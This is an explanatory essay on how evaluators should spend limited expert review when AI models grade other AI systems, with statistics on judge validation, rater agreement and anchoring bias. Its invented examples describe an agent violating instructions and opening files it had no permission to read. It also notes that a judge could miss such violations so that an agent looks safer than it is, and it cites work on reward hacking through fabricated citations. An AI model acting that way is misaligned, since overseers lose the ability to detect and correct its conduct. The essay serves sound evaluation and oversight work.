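# Allocating scarce expert human judgment in automated AI evaluation

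## What is left for people to do when AI systems grade AI systems?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, government institutes run them to look for dangerous capabilities, and businesses run them before they buy. A program can check the answers to some tasks, but many others require a judgment, such as whether medical advice was sound or whether an agent stayed within its instructions. The older method was to have qualified people read those answers, but increasingly another AI model reads them instead.

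A model that grades AI systems is an *automated judge*, though much of the literature calls it an "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Each thing it judges is an *item*, which can be an answer, a pair of answers, or a transcript (the step-by-step record of an agent's run). A qualified person's verdict on an item is an *expert label*, and the number of labels or hours available to an evaluator is the *review budget*. The field is young, and its working rules are still in draft. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, was open for comment until March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

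### From test item to decision

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a large pipeline of this kind. It starts from about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, which range from attempts at misuse to routine work. An "investigator" model acts out each scenario twice with Opus 5, playing the user and often the tools, which yields about 3,200 sessions. A separate model, Mythos 5, then scores every transcript on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic averages the scores, adds error bars and compares the results with those of earlier models as part of its pre-release assessment.

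People wrote most of the scenarios and read the charts. They can also step in at every stage between. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an intergovernmental guide from NAAIMES (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes), covers most of those stages. It advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand before the run where they can. During and after the run, someone should read transcripts, especially those from failed or odd runs, because an average score does not show whether the model misread its instructions, found the answer key online or ran on a badly configured server. At the judging stage, people write the rubric, which is the set of grading instructions the judge applies. They also label a representative sample of items and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts, a process called *judge validation*. The guide mostly covers capability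 tests and leaves aside tests of agents and of behavioural tendencies, which probably require the most reading.

Aggregation is easier to overlook. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the judging pipeline combined several small decisions into each final label, so a label could have been wrong even if most of those decisions were right. The researchers therefore had four people and two AI models rate the final labels. In the last stage, the decision itself, a person has to say which error is worse. In NAAIMES's example of a hiring tool, one firm may fear overlooking strong candidates while another may mainly want to filter out weak ones, so the same scores can suit one firm but not the other.

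Another part of Anthropic's work on Opus 5 shows how small the human role can get. To look for surprising behaviour during training, staff used AI tools to summarise roughly 1.5 million training episodes and reviewed the summaries along with underlying transcripts. Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims directly. That seems a sensible use of the person's time, but the person then depends on what the models found noteworthy.

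### Why another AI judge does not settle the matter

When an AI judge's verdict is in doubt, a second AI judge's approval adds little if nobody knows how often the second judge is right. A third judge has the same problem, so the chain has to end in something other than a model's opinion. For code that can be a test run, and for arithmetic a known answer. No such check exists for the quality of a free-form response, where human judgment defines the correct label, as Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test*.

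Experiments suggest that the worry is practical as well as logical. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 buggy programs and then checked one another's output. On the output that people had labelled, most of the checkers passed more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. Those models are now a generation or more old, but a study with newer ones points the same way. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether AI models could vet test items, each a pair of sentences in which one is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. On the English set, six of seven AI validators did worse than a single human judge at finding the problem pairs. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, matched one person but not a panel of three. Models that had to choose the better sentence almost always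 gave the test's official answer. AI judges may also make the same mistakes as each other, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes dividing the work to avoid the circularity of AI grading AI. People decide which points a good answer must contain, and the model matches large numbers of answers against those points. The proposal is more a design argument from a prototype than a measured result, but it puts people at the step where no outside check exists.

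### Two hundred reviews and ten thousand transcripts

An invented example makes the trade-offs concrete. An evaluator has 10,000 transcripts of an AI agent at work and wants to know how often the agent violated its instructions. An automated judge reads them all and flags 1,000. The evaluator can pay for 200 expert reviews. If experts read everything (and never erred, which is untrue of real experts), they would find this:

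| | Real violation | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Judge does not flag | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The true violation rate is 590 in 10,000, or 5.9%, but the evaluator can see only the right-hand column, down to the 9,000.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true failures that the judge flags, here 500 of 590, or about 85%. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable transcripts that it leaves unflagged, here 8,910 of 9,410, or about 95%. Both numbers are necessary because a useless judge can still have high overall agreement with experts. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the experts on 9,410 transcripts, or 94.1%, the same number as this judge.

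*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) ran into this problem when it used an AI judge to sort citations into real and fabricated. The preregistered plan required 90% agreement with hand-checked labels, and the pipeline reached 96%. That figure could not rule out a judge that called every citation real. Further labelling of 73 fabricated citations showed that the judge caught 78% of them, with a plausible range from 67% to 86%. Even this estimate depends on one person's judgment, because the author supplied all the human labels.

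*Bias* is the amount by which a method misses on average, however much data it gets. The judge in the example reports a rate of 10% when the truth is 5.9%, a bias of 4.1 percentage points. The reported rate follows from the true rate *p* by a simple formula:

reported rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Here the two terms both happen to be 5%, so half of the judge's flags are false alarms. Because violations are rare, a small error rate on the many acceptable transcripts produces as many flags as the violations do.

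*Variance* measures how much an estimate would vary from one random sample to another. Suppose the evaluator ignores the judge and has experts label 200 randomly chosen transcripts. She expects about 12 violations but could find 8 or 16 by chance. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical size of the error. Here it is √(0.059 × 0.941 / 200), or about 1.7 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. It extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 5.9% would give an interval from about 2.6% to 9.2%.

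That interval is wide, and the judge's own looks much better. If the 10,000 transcripts are a random draw from all the agent's work, the judge's 10% has an interval of about 9.4% to 10.6%, which is narrow but does not contain the true rate. Error bars computed over many machine-scored sessions reflect only variance, so adding transcripts will shrink them without reducing the judge's bias.

### What each use of an expert hour buys

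With 200 reviews in hand, the evaluator has at least five things to do with them.

She can validate the judge. This gives her an estimate of its sensitivity and specificity that she can apply to later batches, as long as the material stays similar. Validation takes more work than it sounds, because a random sample of 200 items contains about 12 violations. The sensitivity estimate depends on those 12, and one more miss moves it by 8 points.

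She can use a random sample to estimate the violation rate directly, as above, without relying on the judge. The same 200 labels can also validate the judge, since it has scored those transcripts too. The two uses therefore compete for labels less than they might appear to.

Experts can settle disputes by reviewing items on which two AI judges disagree or which the developer contests. This produces correct verdicts on hard cases and often reveals that the rubric was ambiguous. Disputed items are not typical, though, so the violation rate among them is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. This kind of *escalation*, the passing of an item from a judge to a person, is appealing because it is efficient. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of development teams, describes automated scores as early indicators of where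 limited human review should go. It also notes that judges inherit the biases of the models they assess, which makes it hard to know when to trust those scores.

She can read the high-stakes items. In 200 flagged transcripts she would find about 100 real violations, compared with 12 in 200 random transcripts and 2 in 200 unflagged ones. Reading flagged transcripts is therefore by far the best way to find failures that need fixing or are grave enough to stop a release. But she would learn nothing about the 90 violations that the judge missed.

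An evaluator can also have experts check whether the test's scenarios are realistic, its reference answers are right, and its rubric defines a violation in a way that a specialist would accept. A fault in any of these distorts the score of every system tested, and careful labelling under a bad rubric won't fix it. Correcting a single item improves every later run.

### What a label costs

At the low end, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses an illustrative cost of $5 per human judgment, or $50,000 for 10,000 items. It puts the cost of an AI judge at a cent or less per item, or at most $100 for the same 10,000 items.

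Specialists cost more than workers who do simple tasks, which pay $12 to $25 an hour in the wider industry. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on the expert marketplace Mercor, gives an average of $111 an hour on the platform, and ranges of $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Some advertised rates are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, lists up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. These rates cover both training and grading models, and most people earn less than an advertised maximum.

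*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist. At that rate, and at the paper's assumed five minutes per label, one label costs about $42. The paper also notes that computing an AI judge's reliability exactly would take human labels on the full dataset, which is the work the judge was supposed to replace.

For the invented evaluator, 200 five-minute reviews take about 17 hours, which costs roughly $1,850 at Mercor's average rate and $8,300 at the oncologist's. If the reviews cover long agent transcripts and take half an hour each, they cost $11,100 to $50,000, and the higher amount would pay for 10,000 of the $5 judgments. The right specialist may also be unavailable at any advertised rate.

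### Replace or supplement

Researchers disagree about what the human labels are for. Some use them to test a judge, which replaces the human raters once it passes. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a statistical procedure for this, arguing that the field had no rigorous standard for when replacement is justified. The newer version by Omar and colleagues takes items that at least three people have labelled, swaps one person's label for the judge's, and compares agreement within the panel before and after the swap. By default, the judge passes if the data rule out, at the 5% level, a rise in disagreement of more than 10%.

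Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed the exam in 71 of 201 pairings, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. Replacing people with judges is therefore sometimes defensible, depending mainly on the task. The exam often needs only about 100 items, but at three labels each that is 300 labels, more than the hypothetical evaluator has. Other teams use less formal versions of the exam. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts relabel a sample of the judges' decisions without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, which the paper takes as support for using the judges at scale.

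The other camp holds that judges only supplement human ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to the usual practice of collecting expert ratings, computing an agreement figure and then throwing the ratings away. Kim instead treats the human rating as the quantity to estimate. The judge scores everything, experts score a random subsample, and their labels correct the judge's average. Kim also argues that one agreement figure can conceal very uneven performance, citing work on empathic communication in which expert–judge agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, also concludes that judges complement clinical experts and do not replace them, though it found moderate to strong agreement in many settings. NAAIMES similarly recommends automated scoring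 as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review.

In the invented example, an evaluator who accepts the judge because of its 94% agreement reports a violation rate of 10%, while one who keeps the labels in the calculation can bring that figure closer to 5.9%. Replacing the experts is attractive because the next 10,000 transcripts would need none, and for some purposes the bias may not matter. Anthropic treats its audit scores as useful mainly for comparing models. If a second agent had a true violation rate of 3.9%, the same judge would report about 8.4% for it and 10% for the first, so the ranking would still be correct. But the ranking is reliable only while the judge's error rates are the same for both agents. If an agent broke its instructions in ways the judge did not recognise, the judge's sensitivity and the agent's reported rate would both fall. The agent would look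 safer than it was, and the labels from the earlier validation would not reveal the change.

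## How reliable is an expert's verdict?

The table of 10,000 transcripts is based on the assumption that experts never err. Real experts disagree with one another, and sometimes they agree and are all wrong. *Reliability* means that two reviewers would give the same item the same label, and *validity* means that the labels measure what the evaluator wanted to know. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, illustrates the difference in an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times with a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. A reviewer who checks the facts passes the answer, while one who asks whether a citizen could act on it fails it. Two reviewers who checked only the facts would agree, but their labels wouldn't show whether a citizen could act on the answer.

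The same can happen with the agent transcripts. Suppose 200 random transcripts contain 12 violations, and in 5 of those the agent opened files it had no permission to read. Two experts who wrongly believe the instructions allowed this will both pass those 5. They will agree on all 200 transcripts and report a violation rate of 3.5% when the true rate is 6%. A third expert with the same belief would only add to the agreement. Someone has to check what the instructions forbid, either by rereading them or by asking whoever wrote them.

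### Agreement beyond chance

Consistency is at least easy to measure, though many researchers don't report it. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long AI-written texts. More than half did not report whether their human reviewers agreed, and less than a third explained how disagreements were resolved.

When violations are rare, a plain percentage flatters two experts just as it flattered the judge that never flagged anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Suppose two experts label the same 200 random transcripts:

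| | B: violation | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: violation | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| A: acceptable | 4 | 184 | 188 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

They agree on 192 of 200, or 96%. But each calls 6% of transcripts violations, and two people handing out labels at random at that rate would both say "violation" 0.4% of the time and both say "acceptable" 88.4% of the time. Chance alone therefore produces about 88.7% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the experts fill:

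kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, the experts' agreement is (0.960 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.65, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. This is a fairer measure than the raw agreement of 0.960, because the experts agreed on only 8 of the 16 transcripts that at least one of them flagged.

Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of items. If the 200 transcripts had come from the judge's flagged pile, and the experts had again disagreed on 8 but agreed on 92 violations, their raw agreement would still be 96% and kappa would be 0.92. That counts as "almost perfect" on a common scale, even though the experts would disagree just as often as before.

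Agreement between judges also depends on how hard the question is. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two people scored whether pairs of entries matched and reached a kappa of 0.902. They gave true matches 9.8 points on average and non-matches about 1.9, so few cases can have been close. The task in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) was harder. Three PhD-level economists or quantitative social scientists judged 280 runs of AI-assisted research on feasibility, the credibility of the causal argument and the consistency of the output. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.67. Judging an agent's long transcript is probably closer to this second task.

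### More items or more raters

If experts disagree, an evaluator can ask several of them about each item, but every extra opinion on one item leaves one fewer for another. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*. They used a simulator because testing every split with real people would have required more labels than their lab could afford.

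The simulator first estimates from existing datasets how often people disagree. It then generates a set of items with several human labels each, along with responses from two simulated AI models. Model A answers just as the human crowd does. Model B does the same but adds some random noise, so A is better by construction. A statistical test is then run on the simulated data to see whether it can tell the two models apart at the usual 5% threshold. The experiments covered budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and from 1 to 500 raters per item, with 1,000 repetitions of each setting.

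The datasets mostly covered matters of opinion. One held 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity, another held 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety by 123 people, and a third held 4,554 texts rated for offensiveness by people from 21 countries. The last held 2,000 tweets about jobs, and the team used two of its questions.

The best split depended on the measure. *Accuracy* here compares a model's most common answer with the majority vote of the raters. *Total variation* compares the whole spread of answers, so that a 6-to-4 split counts differently from a 10-to-0 one. At one middling level of noise, these were the smallest budgets that separated the two models, with the number of raters per item that did it most clearly:

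| Dataset | Accuracy: labels (raters per item) | Total variation: labels (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, second question | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that evaluators often need more than ten raters per item, while most now use one to five. Every dataset they studied had some measure for which 1,000 labels or fewer were enough, almost always with more than ten raters per item. For majority-vote accuracy, though, they recommend more items rather than more raters. In one set of simulations with 2,500 labels, the better model came out ahead 86% of the time with one rating on each of 2,500 items, but only 65% of the time with ten ratings on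 each of 250.

There are reasons not to take the large numbers literally. At 120 labels per item, a budget of 1,000 labels covers about 8 items. That works in a simulator that draws every item from a single simple distribution, but 8 of the invented evaluator's transcripts would probably contain no violation. The choice of statistic also matters. When the team looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest significance test, ten raters or fewer did best even for total variation. The team also hasn't tested the advice on freshly collected labels.

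Other results support both collecting more ratings per item and rating more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) examined seven datasets and found cases where as many as 100 responses per item made results more reproducible. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. I think these results are compatible, with more items being better for finding which system wins and more ratings per item better for describing how people differ.

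### When only a handful of people can judge

An evaluator who can reach only four experts in a field can't get ten raters per item. But the argument for ten applies largely to questions such as offensiveness, where the spread of opinion is part of the answer. Whether an agent deleted a file against instructions usually has a correct answer, and for questions like that, the evaluator mostly benefits from using experts to rate more items rather than adding raters to each one.

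If ten experts rate each transcript, her 200 labels would cover only 20 random transcripts, with about one violation among them. One rating per transcript would cover 200 but would not measure consistency. A reasonable compromise is to have experts read 160 transcripts once and 20 twice. The 20 should include many that the judge flagged, since otherwise the pair of experts would have almost no violations to disagree about. Their kappa would then apply to that mix of transcripts, and she should not use it as an estimate for all 10,000.

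A small pool creates another problem, because each person's habits affect many labels. Most earlier work had treated every label as an independent opinion. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) reran the simulations using data that recorded who gave each rating. The same raters had labelled the toxicity comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of labels needed to tell two models apart on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

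If five experts label 40 transcripts each, the evaluator has 200 labels, but they reflect only five people's standards of strictness. One lenient expert affects a fifth of the labels. Assigning the transcripts at random and publishing each expert's violation rate would at least show when one expert is more lenient than the others. It would not help if all five trained in the same place and miss the same violations.

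### Seeing the machine's answer first

*Anchoring* occurs when a first value pulls a later judgment toward it, even though the value is irrelevant. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts the classic demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the UN. Those who saw 10 said 25%, and those who saw 65 said 45%. An automated judge's verdict is a much more plausible anchor than a number on a wheel, and many review tools show it to the expert by default.

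*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers on how AI suggestions affect people's labels. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes from community conversations about health and vaccination, choosing from a list of themes. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Without suggestions, the majority of the five endorsed 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, the majority endorsed 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

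The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided people and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions, although the model itself hadn't improved. An evaluator who validates a judge by showing experts its verdicts is likely to overestimate the judge in the same way. Kappa won't reveal the error, because a shared suggestion also makes the experts agree more with each other. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, although they had an extra question to answer, and they reported more confidence.

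These were crowdworkers on a subjective task, but evidence from radiology suggests that specialists are also swayed, though experience helps. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. It also reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

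A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that very experienced readers did resist false AI alarms. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had falsely marked. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. The very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. A false alarm may be easier to resist than a false all-clear because the reader can examine the marked spot. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which false all-clears cut readers' median sensitivity from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they looked less closely.

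The natural remedy is *blind review*, in which the expert records a verdict before seeing the machine's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this order matters. In the first experiment, 150 laypeople read testimony in three mock criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also gave an assessment, which was wrong in one of the cases. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. In a second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and a finer scale, those who judged first also gave ratings closer to the testimony.

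But the advantage was no longer significant after the people who had judged first saw the machine's wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of them then gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% in the other group. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites the study as showing blind agreement with a wrong judge. That overstates the result, because only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the wrong assessment. By subtraction, 67 chose "medium", so the machine seems mostly to have made people unsure.

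Evaluators should lock an expert's first verdict. The expert can then see the judge's reasoning and may change their mind for good reasons, but evaluators should record the new verdict in a separate column and not count it toward judge validation. Hiding the judge's score isn't enough if the queue is labelled "flagged", because the label reveals how the judge scored the item.

Blind review has drawbacks. According to the University of New Hampshire page, grading a long answer alone against a complicated rubric is tiring, and people revise their criteria as they go. Blind review also protects only the label, not the decisions that follow. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors who had classified a breast image correctly still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases. Someone deciding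 on a release could likewise have sound labels and still follow a reassuring but wrong automated score.

### Rare violations and long queues

People who search for something rare may also miss more of it, because they come to expect nothing. Mammography screening is a comparable task, since nearly all the women screened are healthy. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used 758 old screening mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read the set without knowing how many cancers it held. They recalled 81% of the women with cancer, up from 61% in the original screening, but cleared only 67% of the healthy women, down from 98%.

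The researchers think that the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and unintentionally lowered their threshold. That is plausible but not certain, because the original readers were different people, had patients' histories, and made decisions that affected real women. Still, the pattern looks more like a change of threshold than a change in skill, since the readers both caught more cancers and raised more false alarms.

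Suppose an expert reads 200 random transcripts, 12 of which contain violations, with the accuracy of those original screeners. She finds about 7 of the violations and wrongly flags about 4 acceptable transcripts. Her total of 11 is close to the true count, even though she missed 5 violations. If she then reads only flagged transcripts, her threshold for calling something a violation may drop, which would make her labels from the two sets hard to compare. Mixing flagged and random transcripts in one unmarked queue would keep her threshold steadier. Evaluators can also hide items with known answers in the queue to see what reviewers miss.

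A second reader helps less than they might. In the Swedish system, two radiologists read each mammogram and discuss it if either flags it. The discussion can remove false alarms, but they never discuss a cancer that both missed. In the enriched set without AI help, at least one reader flagged 84% of the cancers, and this fell to 81% after discussion.

Fatigue probably makes rare violations even harder to catch, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did not vary session length, so their figures don't measure its effect. Their readers spent about 21 seconds on each mammogram, while an expert might spend half an hour on a transcript. An evaluator can check for fatigue with little extra work by shuffling the queue and comparing how often each expert reports violations early and late in the day.

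### When the reviewer is the weaker party

All of this assumes that an alert, unprompted expert can recognise a failure. That becomes doubtful once the system under test is better at the task than the reviewer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, without measuring this, that AI-generated research will contain errors that human review is especially unlikely to catch. Developers train models on human feedback, which rewards work that looks correct to the people judging it, and the remaining errors may not resemble the ones people make.

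*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) measures how reliably people judge a coding agent's work in ordinary programming. Thirty-six people completed tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. The researchers tracked their eye movements, actions and stated confidence. Participants who missed a silent defect were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some had that evidence but misread it.

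Weak reviewers also distort the validation of a judge. The expert above flagged 11 transcripts, 7 correctly and 4 wrongly, and missed 5 violations. Measured against her labels, a judge that is right about every transcript appears to have a sensitivity of 64%, because it flags 7 of her 11. The 5 violations she missed count as its false alarms. Past a certain point, improving a judge no longer raises its score, and a judge that copies the expert's mistakes scores higher than one that is correct.

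Experience clearly helps experts resist bad suggestions, as the radiology studies show. Tools help only if people use them on the right question, and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often didn't. This weakens the usual reply that experts do much better with enough time, proper tools or an AI critic to point out flaws. An evaluator can fix some of these problems by requiring experts to attach the check they ran, so that someone else can inspect the evidence for an "acceptable" verdict.

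*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested versions of the reply in two studies. In one, some participants considered an AI system's arguments for both possible answers before deciding. In the other, everyone could research the system's claims online, and one group also got research guidance from the same model that had written the answers. Confirmation bias is an obstacle because people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, and research time helps little if the reviewer spends it confirming the first answer.

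The case for an AI critic is stronger in principle, because a critic can draw on information the reviewer lacks. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a second model that monitors a person's conversation with an AI system and privately warns them when something seems wrong. Related proposals have two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, or train one model to criticise another's work.

The Swedish mammography study illustrates the trade-off, although its AI gave a second opinion on images rather than critiquing another model. After a six-week break, the same radiologists reread the enriched set with the AI's findings on screen. They cleared 86% of healthy women, up from 67%, and made 610 correct decisions out of 758, up from 562. They also caught 16 cancers they had previously missed, but missed 39 they had previously caught. AI help made the radiologists more accurate overall but worse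 at finding cancers, which is a worse result if missed failures matter most.

So an AI critic may well be worth having, but an evaluator needs to know which errors it adds. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person judge first and the machine second, with another person or a committee settling any disagreements. Each disagreement uses another of the same 200 reviews.

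## How many expert labels does it take to trust an automated judge?

Two hundred expert labels are usually enough to expose a bad judge, but too few to correct a fairly good one precisely when violations are rare. Teams seldom work out in advance how many labels they need, and Kim notes that they don't usually justify the sample size they choose. The official guide from NAAIMES, which builds on NIST's draft, recommends validating judges but sets no sample size or pass mark.

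### Running a validation

The evaluator should first freeze the judge, including its model version, settings, prompt and rubric. People usually adjust a judge's prompt until it agrees with some labelled examples, so its agreement on those examples overstates how well it will do on new ones. NAAIMES warns about this problem for test protocols in general, and advises evaluators to tune on one set of items and report results from another. Labels used to tune the prompt therefore leave fewer for checking the judge. Suppose the hypothetical evaluator tuned her judge on older material and still has all 200 labels.

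She then draws 200 transcripts at random from the full 10,000. Drawing them from the flagged pile would yield more violations, but the judge has by definition caught every violation in that pile, so its sensitivity would come out at 100%. An expert reads the sample in a shuffled queue, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and locks each label. A typical result would look like this:

| | Expert: violation | Expert: acceptable | Total |
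|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Judge does not flag | 2 | 178 | 180 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The judge caught 10 of 12 violations, a sensitivity of 83%, and correctly passed 178 of 188 non-violations, a specificity of 94.7%. The 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for small samples, are about 55% to 95% for sensitivity and 90% to 97% for specificity. This rules out a judge that never flags anything, but the judge might still miss anywhere from one in twenty violations to nearly half of them.

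The last step is to have a second expert label some or all of the same transcripts, because nobody can expect a judge to agree with experts more than experts agree with each other. The two experts in the previous section's example had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.65. The judge and the expert in this table agree on 94% of transcripts, for a kappa of 0.59, so by this measure the judge is almost as good as a second expert.

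But the experts' disagreements cancelled out, so each found 12 violations, while the judge flagged 20. Kappa gives little indication of whether two raters' disagreements all go in the same direction, so a judge can pass this comparison and still report a violation rate far above the experts'. An evaluator who wants to estimate the violation rate also needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

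### Correcting the flagged rate

If she knew the judge's error rates exactly, she could remove their effect. The formula for the reported rate, given earlier, adds the violations that the judge catches to its false alarms. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate *p* gives:

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for *p* then gives the correction:

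true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the flagged rate minus the rate at which the judge would flag transcripts if all of them were acceptable. The denominator is *Youden's J*, which measures how much more often the judge flags a violation than an acceptable transcript. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. With the true error rates from the table of 10,000 transcripts, the correction turns the flagged rate of 10% into a violation rate of 0.047 / 0.794, or 5.9%.

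The estimated violation rate of 5.9% depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the evaluator put specificity two points lower, at 92.7%, she would calculate a rate of 3.5%, and if she put it two points higher, she would calculate 8.2%. Sensitivity matters much less here because so few of the transcripts are violations. Underestimating it by ten points would raise the estimate only to 6.7%.

The number of labels needed follows from the usual margin of error:

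margin = 1.96 × √(specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of acceptable items)

To estimate a specificity of 94.7% to within two points, the evaluator needs expert labels on about 480 acceptable transcripts, which means labeling about 510 random transcripts. That would take 43 hours at five minutes each, or 255 hours at half an hour each. Estimating sensitivity to within ten points would take about 50 violations, and therefore about 850 random transcripts, but in this example the extra precision would hardly change the corrected rate.

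Lee and colleagues also give an interval for the corrected rate, which combines three sources of uncertainty:

variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *p*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Here *r* is the flagged rate among the *n* transcripts the judge evaluated, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of acceptable transcripts and violations experts labelled. With the 200 labels above and the small-sample adjustment, the interval runs from about 1.4% to 10.8%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for roughly 84% of the variance and sampling the 10,000 transcripts for only 3%, so running the judge on more transcripts would barely narrow the interval.

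This interval is wider than the 2.6% to 9.2% the evaluator would get by ignoring the judge and counting violations in a random sample of the same size. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores that about 6% of the sample were violations. Lee and colleagues likewise find that the corrected estimate beats human labels alone only for some combinations of true rate, sensitivity and specificity. Estimators that combine scores and labels item by item also use the share of violations in the labeled sample.

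The correction is more useful for the next batch, when the evaluator has the judge's scores but no new labels. If the judge flags 12% of another 10,000 similar transcripts, the corrected rate is 8.4%. If it flags only 4%, the formula gives −1.7%, which is impossible. A negative rate means the judge flags fewer transcripts than its estimated false alarm rate alone would produce, so either the specificity estimate was too low or the judge behaves differently on the new material.

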